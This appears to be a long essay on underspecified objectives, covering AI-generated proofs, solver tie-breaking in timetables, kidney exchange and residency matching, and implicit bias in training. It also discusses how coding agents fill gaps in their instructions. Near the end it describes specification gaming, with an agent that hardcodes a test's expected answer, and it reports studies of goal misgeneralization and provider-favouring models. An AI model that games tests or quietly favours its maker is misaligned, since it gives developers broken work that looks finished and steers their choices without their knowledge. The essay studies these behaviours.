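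The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which was once impossible. In this view, Alpöge literally discovered the proof, like someone who finds the right book in an endless library. When a reader objected, Persiflage conceded that the comparison wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. Leaving the question open seems reasonable for now, since mathematics has no equivalent of patent law's rules on who counts as an inventor.

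The builders deserve credit for making the search possible, as Deep Blue's programmers do, but they built a general system. According to 凤凰网, Cogentic's designers even barred its coordinating program from guessing the answer or favouring a line of attack, so it can only allocate effort and look for blind spots. The designers can fairly say that they built something able to prove the Cohen–Lenstra case, but the further claim that they had the idea for the proof is doubtful.

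The 3SUM algorithm also builds on older mathematics. It adapts a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity of Arnold Schönhage's. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Claude's contribution was to find a combination that worked, which no builder or operator chose.

### What the checker leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so the checker accepts that 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgot this could receive a valid proof of a theorem they didn't intend, much as a compiler can correctly translate a C program that its programmer misunderstood.

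Formal statements do not always match the claims they are meant to express. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 claimed proofs at once, with Lean versions for about 42% of the accompanying papers. Johan Commelin, who directs the organization that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that human experts have to read the Lean statements. Some appeared to him to be weaker than the papers' claims, though he had not confirmed this. An AI's search can sometimes help find such mismatches. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* describes an AI system that, while working through a set of competition problems, found 15 whose formal statements did not match the English. The system proposed corrections, and people checked each one before the benchmark's maintainers accepted them.

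A problem can also be stated exactly as it was first written and still admit an answer that few people had in mind. The Clay Institute's wording allows an outside force, so OpenAI's proof fully satisfies it. The proof does not show whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

The checker also accepts any valid proof, while mathematicians prefer some valid proofs to others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced part of the argument Anthropic gave them with known reductions, partly because these strengthened the connection to earlier work. They left out algorithms with slightly better exponents because those algorithms were much more complicated. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month. So an objective that is complete for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can be underspecified for someone who wants to know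 why it is true.

A machine-checked proof can be extremely hard for people to understand. Buckmaster and Alpöge's first proof passed Lean's check, but Buckmaster considered its English explanation barely readable. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a checked proof, about 43.1 million lines of Lean long, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The mathematician Daniel Litt suggested treating OpenAI's October papers as something like "raw data". Voss reports that twenty-five Fields medalists had already complained in an open letter that AI labs were putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding.

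Pagano's work on the Cohen–Lenstra proof shows that understanding a proof can lead to new results. Lean's verification of the proof did not depend on his reading it, but by studying the agents' argument for the number five, he extracted a method that applies to any odd prime. He gave the method to the agents. According to 凤凰网, they used it to find a new proof of a 1971 theorem about the number three, and to show that three divides the size of the class group in a positive proportion of the number systems built on square roots.

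## Constraint solvers, kidney exchange and school timetables

Schools and hospitals often get timetables and other plans from constraint solvers, programs that take a list of conditions and search for an arrangement that meets them all. A mathematician who only wants to know whether her theorem is true can use any valid proof, but a school has more reason to care which valid timetable it gets, because it has to follow that timetable.

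Using a solver is a form of declarative programming, in which the user states what must be true of the result and leaves the method to the machine. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, summed up the idea in the title of a 1979 paper, *Algorithm = Logic + Control*. The logic is the knowledge about the problem, such as the rule that a teacher can't be in two rooms at once, and the control is how the computer uses that knowledge, such as which teacher it places first. Kowalski pointed out that programmers can make a program faster by improving the control without changing the logic.

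This division suits the tool view very well, because the user supplies all the logic and the machine supplies only control. But it works neatly only when the control affects nothing except how soon the answer arrives. If several answers meet the conditions, the control also determines which one the user gets.

### A timetable with four answers

Suppose a small school has one laboratory and three teachers, Ann, Ben and Cara, who each need it for one lesson a week. The laboratory has three free periods, on Monday morning, Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon. No two lessons can share a period, and Cara doesn't work on Mondays. There are six ways to assign the periods, but two put Cara on Monday, which leaves four valid timetables.

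A simple solver takes the teachers in the order the school listed them and gives each one the earliest free period. Ann gets Monday, Ben gets Wednesday and Cara gets Friday. This meets every condition, so the solver stops.

If the solver tries the latest periods first, it gives Ann Friday and Ben Wednesday, leaving Cara only Monday, which she can't do. It then goes back to its last choice, moves Ben to Monday, and gives Cara Wednesday. Many solvers instead start with whoever has the fewest options, because this usually exposes impossible combinations sooner. Here that is Cara, who gets Wednesday. Ann and Ben then have two options each, so the solver follows the order of the list and gives Ann Monday and Ben Friday.

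| Solver's default | Monday morning | Wednesday morning | Friday afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| List order, earliest period first | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| List order, latest period first | Ben | Cara | Ann |
| Fewest options first, earliest period first | Ann | Cara | Ben |

The school's conditions are the same in every row, yet each default gives Friday afternoon to a different teacher. Whoever wrote these defaults probably chose them for speed or simplicity. If the school lists its staff alphabetically and keeps the first default, teachers near the end of the alphabet will tend to get the late periods every year.

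The logic programming language Prolog has a similar default. As *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (2023) explains, Prolog starts with the leftmost part of the user's query, tries the first applicable rule in the program, and backtracks if that fails. Swapping two rules can therefore change which answer comes first, even though the program's logical meaning stays the same.

### Promising to accept any answer

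Computer scientists have a convention that when a specification allows several results, the user promises to accept any of them. The C standard similarly lets compilers choose among the results it allows.

Dijkstra (1975) built the convention into a small programming language in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. Each command has a guard, a condition that must be true before the machine may run it. If several guards are true, the machine may run any one of their commands. One of Dijkstra's programs finds the position of the largest value in a list. Given the list 5, 9, 9, it starts with the first position as its best so far and moves to the second when it finds a 9 there. At the next 9, the guards for keeping the second position and for switching to the third are both true, so the program may return either. If the numbers are exam marks and the program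 is picking a prizewinner, this choice decides which of two students gets the prize.

*Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* explains that, under this convention, a program is correct only if every possible run achieves the goal. Computer scientists later called this "demonic" nondeterminism, as if a demon made each choice as unhelpfully as the guards allow. The prizewinner program meets this standard, but meeting it guarantees only that, whatever the demon chooses, the result will satisfy the condition the programmer wrote down.

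Dijkstra wanted to simplify programs by leaving some arbitrary choices to the implementation, according to *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019). He also wanted to restore a symmetry that ordinary "if … then … else" statements lack, since they force the programmer to put one case first. He admitted to "considerable mental resistance" to nondeterminism, because on the machines he was used to, getting different results from different runs of a program was a strong sign of faulty hardware. A year later he saw deterministic programs as a rather dull special case.

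In a 1973 note he also tried limiting the machine's freedom by requiring it to choose in "fair random order", so that it could not neglect an available command forever. The next day he called this a mistake, because it made it too tricky to prove that a program would finish. The convention he settled on allows a machine to take the first available command every time. So someone who promises to accept any result has also agreed to accept the same one every time, even if it is the timetable that puts Cara on Friday.

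Dijkstra wrote that the programmer could take the promise back by removing the choice himself if, "at second thought, he does care" which alternative the machine takes. He mentions efficiency as the reason, but a head teacher might have the same second thought on seeing Cara's name next to Friday for the third year running.

Programmers also call this convention "don't care" nondeterminism. The Constraints Archive's *Don't Know / Don't Care nondeterminism* gives the example of a teacher who tells a class that one of them must clean the board before the lesson, and doesn't care who. The choice may still matter to the student who ends up cleaning it.

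In the logic language Mercury, a programmer who wants one solution and doesn't mind which has to declare this explicitly, according to *Interfacing nondeterministic code with the real world*, a chapter of the language's manual. The program then commits to the first solution it finds. Any code that uses the result generally needs the same declaration, as does any code that uses that code, up to the top of the program. The programmer can end this chain by promising that all the solutions are equivalent in every way that matters to the program. For example, a search for the largest number in a set meets this condition, because the answer is the same whatever order the program looks through the set.

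The head teacher can honestly say that any of her four timetables will do, but not that they are all the same, which is a stronger claim. When she says any will do, she is also speaking for other people. In Mercury, a declaration that any result will do has to spread to everything that depends on the result, but the school's software doesn't require Ann, Ben or Cara to agree that any timetable will do.

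### Kidney exchange

People who depend on a kidney exchange have much more at stake. Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing but incompatible relative. An exchange looks for other pairs in the same position so that they can trade donors. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find these trades (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*).

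The algorithm treats each patient-donor pair as a single point, and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, or cycle, is a possible set of transplants in which each patient receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. Hospitals have to perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney, so exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Many also use chains, which begin with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

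A matching is a set of cycles and chains that have no pair in common. The simplest objective is to match as many patients as possible. For each cycle or chain c, the solver has a variable x_c, which is 1 if the exchange uses c and 0 otherwise, and a weight w_c, which here is the number of patients who would receive a kidney. It maximizes the sum of all the w_c x_c without using any pair twice. Once cycles can contain more than two pairs, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An exchange with many pairs therefore needs a search.

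Freedman and colleagues give an example with three patient-donor pairs. One patient has blood type A and a type B donor. The other two patients each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so two patients will get kidneys and one of the type B patients will have to wait. They write that the choice between those two "depends on details of the solver".

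An exchange that only maximizes the number of transplants leaves open which patients receive them. Most real exchanges narrow that choice by adding weights, which a committee often sets in an ad hoc and opaque way. The American policy considered many factors, including which hospital had registered the patient and donor and whether the patient had previously donated an organ. With these weights, people do make the choice, though few patients are likely to know what the committee decided.

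### Asking people how to break the ties

Freedman and colleagues tried a more systematic way to set the weights. They asked 100 people online to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as something to consider, health habits such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. The next most common answer, whether the patient had dependents, appeared 18 times. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

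The researchers kept the top three attributes and reduced each to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. For each of the 28 possible pairs of these eight kinds of patient, another 289 people then decided who should get a single kidney.

Freedman and colleagues report that participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer in only 6.4%. They chose the young light drinker with past cancer more often (76.8%) than the young heavy drinker without it (63.2%), so drinking seems to have mattered more to them than past cancer.

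To turn these answers into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score p. The probability that someone will choose patient i over patient j is then

p_i / (p_i + p_j).

The top patient's score was 1, the next was 0.236 and the lowest was 0.003. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the top patient over the next one about 81% of the time (1/1.236). As Freedman and colleagues point out, this does not mean that saving the top patient is four times as important as saving the next.

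The adapted algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first ignores them and finds the largest number of patients it can match. It then solves the problem again, requiring that at least that many patients receive kidneys, and picks the matching with the highest total score. One favoured patient can therefore never displace two others. The researchers set this limit because they had never asked survey respondents to compare different numbers of patients.

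However, the survey had not asked people to compare two groups of the same size either, which the algorithm has to do whenever it adds up scores. If one matching saves the highest- and lowest-scoring patients and another saves the second- and third-highest, the totals are 1.003 and 0.339, so the algorithm picks the first. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced weights, which ranked the patients in the same order but ranged only from 1 down to 0.993. With these weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.997, so the algorithm picks the second. The 289 people's answers don't show which matching is right. Both sets of weights fit their ranking of the patients, so the result depended on the choice of scale.

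### Who gained and who lost

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each version of the algorithm, each covering five years. Pairs joined and left the pool every day, and planned matches had a 50% chance of going ahead, because many real matches fail at the last minute.

Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. With arbitrary tie-breaking, the algorithm matched about 62% of every kind of patient. When the scores broke the ties, it matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind, with the three highest-scoring kinds doing substantially better and the three lowest-scoring kinds substantially worse. The evenly spaced weights produced almost the same proportions as the original scores, so disagreements like the one above made little difference to the overall figures, though they would affect which of the four patients involved were matched.

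The tie-breaking rule mainly raised or lowered the chances of pairs that are hard to match. These have a type O patient, who can receive only a type O kidney, or a type AB donor, whose kidney only a type AB patient can receive. Other pairs had similarly high chances under both versions.

The two versions do not differ in the number of transplants. This is good evidence for the gap-filling view, since the objective leaves a great deal undecided and people care about how it gets decided. A defender of the tool view can reply that arbitrary tie-breaking gave all eight kinds of patient the same chance, much as a lottery would, and that a lottery is a fair way to choose between people with equal claims. Many people would prefer a lottery to ranking patients by how much they used to drink.

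That is a reasonable defence of lotteries, but a solver's defaults are not quite a lottery. In the simulation, the details that guided the solver were unrelated to patients' age or health. But a real exchange might number its patients by hospital, and its solver might favour low numbers. Patients from some hospitals would then regularly win ties, just as Ann avoids Fridays because her name comes first, and no one could detect this from the total number of transplants.

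Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. The people they surveyed online may not represent the public, and the researchers think that patients, donors and surgeons should have a say. They add that medical training may not help much in judging whether having small children should affect a patient's priority.

### The residency match

Tie-breaking can also matter very little. Each year the National Resident Matching Program, a clearinghouse, fills about 20,000 jobs for new doctors in the United States. Applicants rank the hospital programs where they interviewed, and the programs rank the applicants. The clearinghouse looks for a stable matching, in which no applicant and program would both prefer each other to what they got.

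A matching problem can have more than one stable matching. Suppose Dr Diaz prefers City Hospital to County and Dr Evans prefers County to City, but City prefers Evans and County prefers Diaz. If the doctors apply to the hospitals, each doctor gets their first choice, whereas if the hospitals make the offers, each hospital gets its first choice. Both matchings are stable because the side that would like to swap can't find a willing partner on the other side.

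In the mid-1990s, medical students began to suspect that the clearinghouse's algorithm, in which the programs made the offers, was keeping them from getting good jobs. Student groups and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group called for a change, and the clearinghouse commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants make the offers. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, describe its design and compare the two algorithms on the rankings participants submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996.

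The new algorithm would have changed the results of only 14 to 21 applicants a year, about 0.1% of the total. Of the 91 people affected over the five years, 65 would have done better and 26 worse. None would have done worse in a simple market, but the real one has complications, such as couples who want jobs near each other. The order in which the computer processed applicants and programs mattered even less.

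Interviews take time and money, so each applicant interviews at only a small fraction of the programs and ranks only those. This leaves few ways to rearrange the jobs and keep the matching stable. Roth and Peranson found that the set of stable matchings would be larger if interviews took no time or money. How much a search decides therefore depends on the details of the case as well as the wording of the objective. In this market, "a stable matching" comes close to picking out a single result, though it sounds no more precise than "the most transplants".

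The clearinghouse still treated the remaining choice as important. For the few applicants affected, it could mean living in Seattle rather than Miami, and this argument helped persuade the board, which voted unanimously for the new algorithm. The designers also decided against a random processing order, partly so that the same rankings would always produce the same match.

### School start times in Boston

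In 2017 Boston's public schools used an optimizer built by Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin of MIT to plan new start times. The plan met goals that officials had set, including later starts for teenagers, but the district withdrew it after parents objected. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Bertsimas later said, according to K-12 Dive.

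Parents elsewhere have opposed such changes because of their effects on after-school activities, transport and meal times. If nobody includes these in the objective, an optimizer can disrupt them without lowering its score. Another set of start times may have met Boston's goals equally well and upset fewer families. If so, the objective was underspecified, and the search returned a worse schedule than it could have.

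But any plan that met the goals might have caused much the same anger. In that case, the parents would have been objecting to the goals, or to the priority that officials gave them, and the optimizer would have done just what the officials asked. The withdrawal doesn't show which explanation is right, because the district shelved the whole plan instead of asking for a different one. The district doesn't seem to have turned against optimizers in general, since it kept working with the MIT team to make its transport more efficient.

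Either way, officials set the objective, but parents had to get their children to school. The officials' willingness to accept any plan that met their goals was little evidence that parents would accept it.

### When any solution will do

A user who accepts any solution is making a real choice if she knows that the solutions differ, has a fair idea of how, and still doesn't mind which one she gets. Ashby's car buyer makes such a choice when she spins her coin, because she knows both cars and would be happy with either. Accepting any solution is an oversight if the user didn't know there was a choice and would have added a condition had she known. For example, a head teacher who thinks her conditions allow only one timetable hasn't decided anything about Fridays.

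She could find out by changing the solver's defaults and running it again. If the new timetable makes no difference to her or the staff, she can safely leave the choice to the solver. If she prefers one of them, she can add what she cares about to the objective, perhaps with a rule that nobody gets Friday afternoon two years in a row. With only four timetables, she could read them all. An exchange with hundreds of pairs can't do that, but it can run its past cases under different tie-breaking rules and see who gains, as Roth and Peranson did with the doctors' rankings.

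The user also needs the authority to make the promise for everyone it affects. A head teacher has some authority to decide who works on Friday afternoon, and most teachers would accept that someone has to work then. It is less clear who could promise on behalf of two patients that it doesn't matter which of them gets the kidney. An exchange can reasonably decide that the two have equal claims and should have equal chances. If it then lets the solver break the tie, it should check that the solver gives them equal chances.

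## Trained models and coding agents given incomplete instructions

A school that wants to know why Cara works on Friday afternoons can find the reason in its solver's code. A trained model's choices are harder to trace because nobody wrote them down as rules. People supply examples and a measure of error, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, until the error is small. Training is therefore also a search, and if many sets of weights fit the examples equally well, the algorithm's inductive bias determines which set it finds.

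### One receipt and three prices

Suppose a café receipt shows that one tea and two buns cost £5. A model with two weights, x for the price of a tea and y for the price of a bun, has to learn both prices from this receipt. Its objective is x + 2y = 5, which infinitely many pairs of prices satisfy. Three training methods each start with both prices at zero and take small steps until the error, (x + 2y − 5)², reaches zero.

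Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The bun's price counts twice in the bill, so it always moves twice as far as the tea's, and the method stops with tea at £1 and a bun at £2. Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest effect, so it raises the price of a bun to £2.50 and leaves the price of tea unchanged. Sign descent uses only the direction in which each weight should move, so it raises both prices equally and stops when each is 5/3 of a pound.

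| Training method | Tea (x) | Bun (y) | One tea and two buns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | £1.00 | £2.00 | £5.00 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | £0.00 | £2.50 | £5.00 |
| Sign descent | £1.67 | £1.67 | £5.00 |

All three have zero error on the receipt. For an order of one tea and no buns, the input (1, 0), they predict £1, £0 and £1.67. Most people would rule out free tea, but they would be using knowledge of cafés that isn't on the receipt.

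Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues describe the general pattern for linear models like this one in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018). If gradient descent reaches zero error, it ends at the zero-error solution nearest its starting point in straight-line distance, because every step adds some multiple of an input from the data. With one receipt, the weights can move only in the direction (1, 2), and a line in that direction crosses the set of perfect solutions once. The endpoint therefore depends on the starting point but not on the step size. If the model had started with tea at £3 and buns at nothing, it would have ended with tea at £3.40 and buns at 80p.

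Mirror descent, a wider family of methods, ends at the nearest solution by some other measure of distance. In the café, greedy coordinate descent makes the sum of the two prices as small as possible, and sign descent does the same for the higher price. But such a rule doesn't hold for every method. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with three weights and two data points in which a related method's answer depends on its step size, and even very small steps don't lead to the solution given by the expected rule. People usually choose a step size to make training fast and stable, so a decision about speed can affect the answer, as it can with a solver's defaults.

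A second receipt, for a tea alone, would determine both prices, so the answer would no longer depend on the method. But neural networks often have far more weights than data points, and their designers can't tell as easily what data is missing.

### Models that differ outside the test

Developers usually test a trained model on examples held out of its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much this test can miss. They trained copies of the same model on the same data and varied only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The copies did about equally well on the held-out examples.

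The researchers then gave the copies stress tests, which look for particular weaknesses. Some of these tests compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people. Others add noise to images, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Copies that had looked interchangeable behaved differently on these tests. The researchers found evidence of this in every deep learning application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from patients' health records.

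The training data, a more familiar explanation for a model's faults, can't explain why their copies differ, because the copies were trained on the same examples. By contrast, in an earlier study that they cite, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnoses in the training data, so any accurate copy would probably have the same fault. A hospital that asked for an accurate model would get one from either seed, but the seed might determine how well the model worked with a new scanner.

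Training can also leave open what a system will pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and other obstacles. They rewarded the agent only for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

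This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The designers had stated the reward correctly. But during training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward, and the second seems to have been easier to learn.

Later work confirmed the result and showed that the coin had mattered little. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

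The tool view holds only if the objective inside the machine is the one the person stated, and in CoinRun it was not. Its defenders can fairly point out that the problem was easy to fix. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But to make that fix, the designers had to know that the coin and the right-hand end were the two goals to separate.

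### What language models assume

Most people who use language models never train one. They state their objective in a prompt, often in a sentence or two, and the model fills in what they leave out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, and wrote prompts that stated some of them and left out others.

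In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as a travel adviser's warnings about the weather.

Coding agents, which read and edit files as well as answering questions, have more gaps in their instructions to fill. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four of them a small task-management web program and asked for a new feature. The researchers had picked six details that a programmer could handle in either of two ways. For instance, the program could send a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1", and their tests accepted both. With no relevant code to copy, the four agents, built on models from two companies, shared the same default for each detail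 and followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

The defaults were sensible because in each case the agents used the most direct method, such as sending the number as the program had stored it. The alternative added something the task gave no reason to add. Many human programmers would probably have done the same as the agents.

Zhu and colleagues then restored the existing code, rewrote all of it to use the opposite choices, and told the agents to follow its conventions. The agents complied in 359 of 360 runs. But this instruction also left something out, because it didn't specify which code to follow if files disagreed. Agents adopted the style of three files 96% of the time when those files dealt with tasks, as the new feature did, but only 4% of the time when they dealt with projects. For one agent, moving two examples between files changed the result from none of 15 runs to all 15. A developer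 who wrote "follow the existing conventions" probably didn't have a particular file in mind.

The choice of an outside service can matter more, since a business may pay for it for years. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports which tools Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used when developers' requests named none. The study's publisher, amplifying.ai, sells such measurements to software vendors, so it has some interest in showing that defaults matter. The study covers 761 choices, in which the model picked GitHub Actions all 55 times for automated testing and release, and Stripe all 21 times for payments. It wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model.

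In one project, Fable built its own login system and explained that Supabase, an outside service, needed an account and keys "only you can create". That is a reasonable way to deliver something that works, but the design depended partly on what the agent could do by itself. The developer might have been glad to spend five minutes opening an account.

Other defaults follow ordinary practice. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined which packages of ready-made code agents import when they propose changes to software. The agents' choices matched the norms of each programming language, such as numpy and pandas for working with data in Python. So a developer who wants the usual choice will often get it without asking.

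### Why a default differs from a coin toss

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

A preference like this can have large effects across many users even if none of them minds it. Suppose two payment services would suit 1,000 developers equally well. If each developer chose by tossing a coin, each service would get about 500 customers. If they all let the same agent choose and it always picked the same service, that service would get all 1,000, and no developer could discover this from her own project.

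A model's default can also favour a particular company. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 kinds of programming task for which several companies offer comparable services. Ten of the models had links to one of those companies, and the other three served as a comparison. In one messaging task, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's. Six of the ten linked models favoured their own company's services significantly more than the unlinked models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents building ten-file projects, the largest difference rose to 39.2 points.

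Catal and colleagues measured what the models wrote but not why, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of intent. The bias could come from something as ordinary as the documentation in the training data. But the choices are not random in Ashby's sense, because they correlate with who made the model. Listing the competing services in the prompt did not reliably remove the bias.

A default is better for the user than a coin toss in that she can learn what it is and overrule it. With a default, two developers who both leave the format of their identifiers to an agent will also probably get programs that work together.

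### Do all models give the same answers?

Changing to another model won't help much if models share their defaults. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into numbers that represent meaning and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

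Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison. The original study used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these have a similarity of about 0.11. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72.

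This weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. Pairs in the first study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 other models, and 80.5% of the metaphors included a river. But they point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests. The models may give a narrower range of answers than people do, or they may have learned what people usually write. Either way, a user who wanted an unusual metaphor would be disappointed.

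### How often agents ask

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask the user about it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

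Newer models still don't ask questions often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model passed 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about requirements the user had already stated.

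Whether a model asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside the company's own coding program, but in 10.5% inside another. The paper suggests this is because OpenAI's program gives the model a more obvious way to ask. It also found that the vaguest instructions led agents to guess or stall, because they gave the agents nothing specific to ask about. Agents did not ask more questions when the potential for damage was greater.

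Asking more questions does not solve the problem. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, while users had more to answer. *CONTRA* (2026) describes ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that writes several versions of a program and asks the user about differences in their behaviour. This samples the acceptable set and shows the user where its members differ, but in practice it asks many unnecessary questions. It would also miss any default that every version shares. If all the versions send identifiers as numbers, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did in every run without code to copy, the method finds no difference to ask about.

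### Meeting the objective and defeating its purpose

A developer who would have preferred text identifiers still gets a working feature if the agent sends numbers. In specification gaming, by contrast, the result meets the stated objective but defeats its purpose. Suppose the developer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, and it adds a line that returns the expected answer whenever the input matches the test's. The test now passes, but the program is still broken.

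The CoinRun agent did badly by its designers' own measure when the coin moved, so it was not gaming its objective. The developer's test, by contrast, shows complete success. A more thorough search would not necessarily help her, because the shortcut may be the easiest way to satisfy what she wrote.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that a score can rise sharply without a clear gain in what it is meant to measure. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the answers' variety more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change small enough to be chance. More varied wording may account for much of the rise in the score. Nobody had asked a machine to maximize the score, so this was not gaming, but a search for the highest-scoring prompt could have succeeded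 without giving its user many more ideas.

Gaming is awkward for the tool view because the search's direction did come from the developer's stated objective. If that is enough to make the search her own optimization, then that optimization produced a useless program that she would reject as soon as she read it. She directed the search in a narrow sense, but she never endorsed the result.

### Adding detail, inspecting and retrying

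The best answer in defense of the tool view is that a user who dislikes what she gets after the first prompt can add detail, inspect the result or try again, and so bring the search back to what she wants.

There is strong evidence that adding detail to instructions works. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of asking for a particular coding choice when all the existing code went against it. Without guidance, none of 60 runs produced a working feature that used the choice. A code example raised this to 38, and a written rule that took priority over the existing code raised it to 59. In four real open-source projects, putting a similar rule in the agent's standing instructions raised the number from 0 to 117 out of 120 runs. So a developer who knows that she cares about a detail can control it almost completely.

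But she has to know that there is something to specify. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts even when those requirements were left out. Many of the developers' instructions were therefore unnecessary, but models often missed unstated requirements that depended on circumstances. Listing every requirement can also make models less reliable. Models followed single requirements 98.7% of the time, but GPT-4o followed them only 85.0% of the time when a prompt contained 19. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, probably handle long lists better, but somebody still has to think of what to list.

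A user who inspects the work can find a choice she hadn't thought of, but only if she looks in the right place. The usual tests wouldn't have shown her which kind of identifier she had, because both kinds passed. She would have had to read the code, preferably early, because waiting for the finished project could leave her with much more to undo. In Catal and colleagues' most extreme case, when a model's first file used its own company's service, later files for unrelated jobs used that company's services 90.3% of the time.

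An update may also change the model's habits after the developer has inspected and approved them, even if she keeps the same prompt. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model was 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang and colleagues found that serious declines of this kind were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

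Retrying is less likely to reveal an alternative when an agent strongly favors a default than when it chooses evenly between options. Five runs would show a user both options about 94% of the time if the agent chose evenly between two, but only about 1.4% of the time if it departed from its default once in 360 runs. Rewording the request can also help. In an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, asking for something less obvious reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%.

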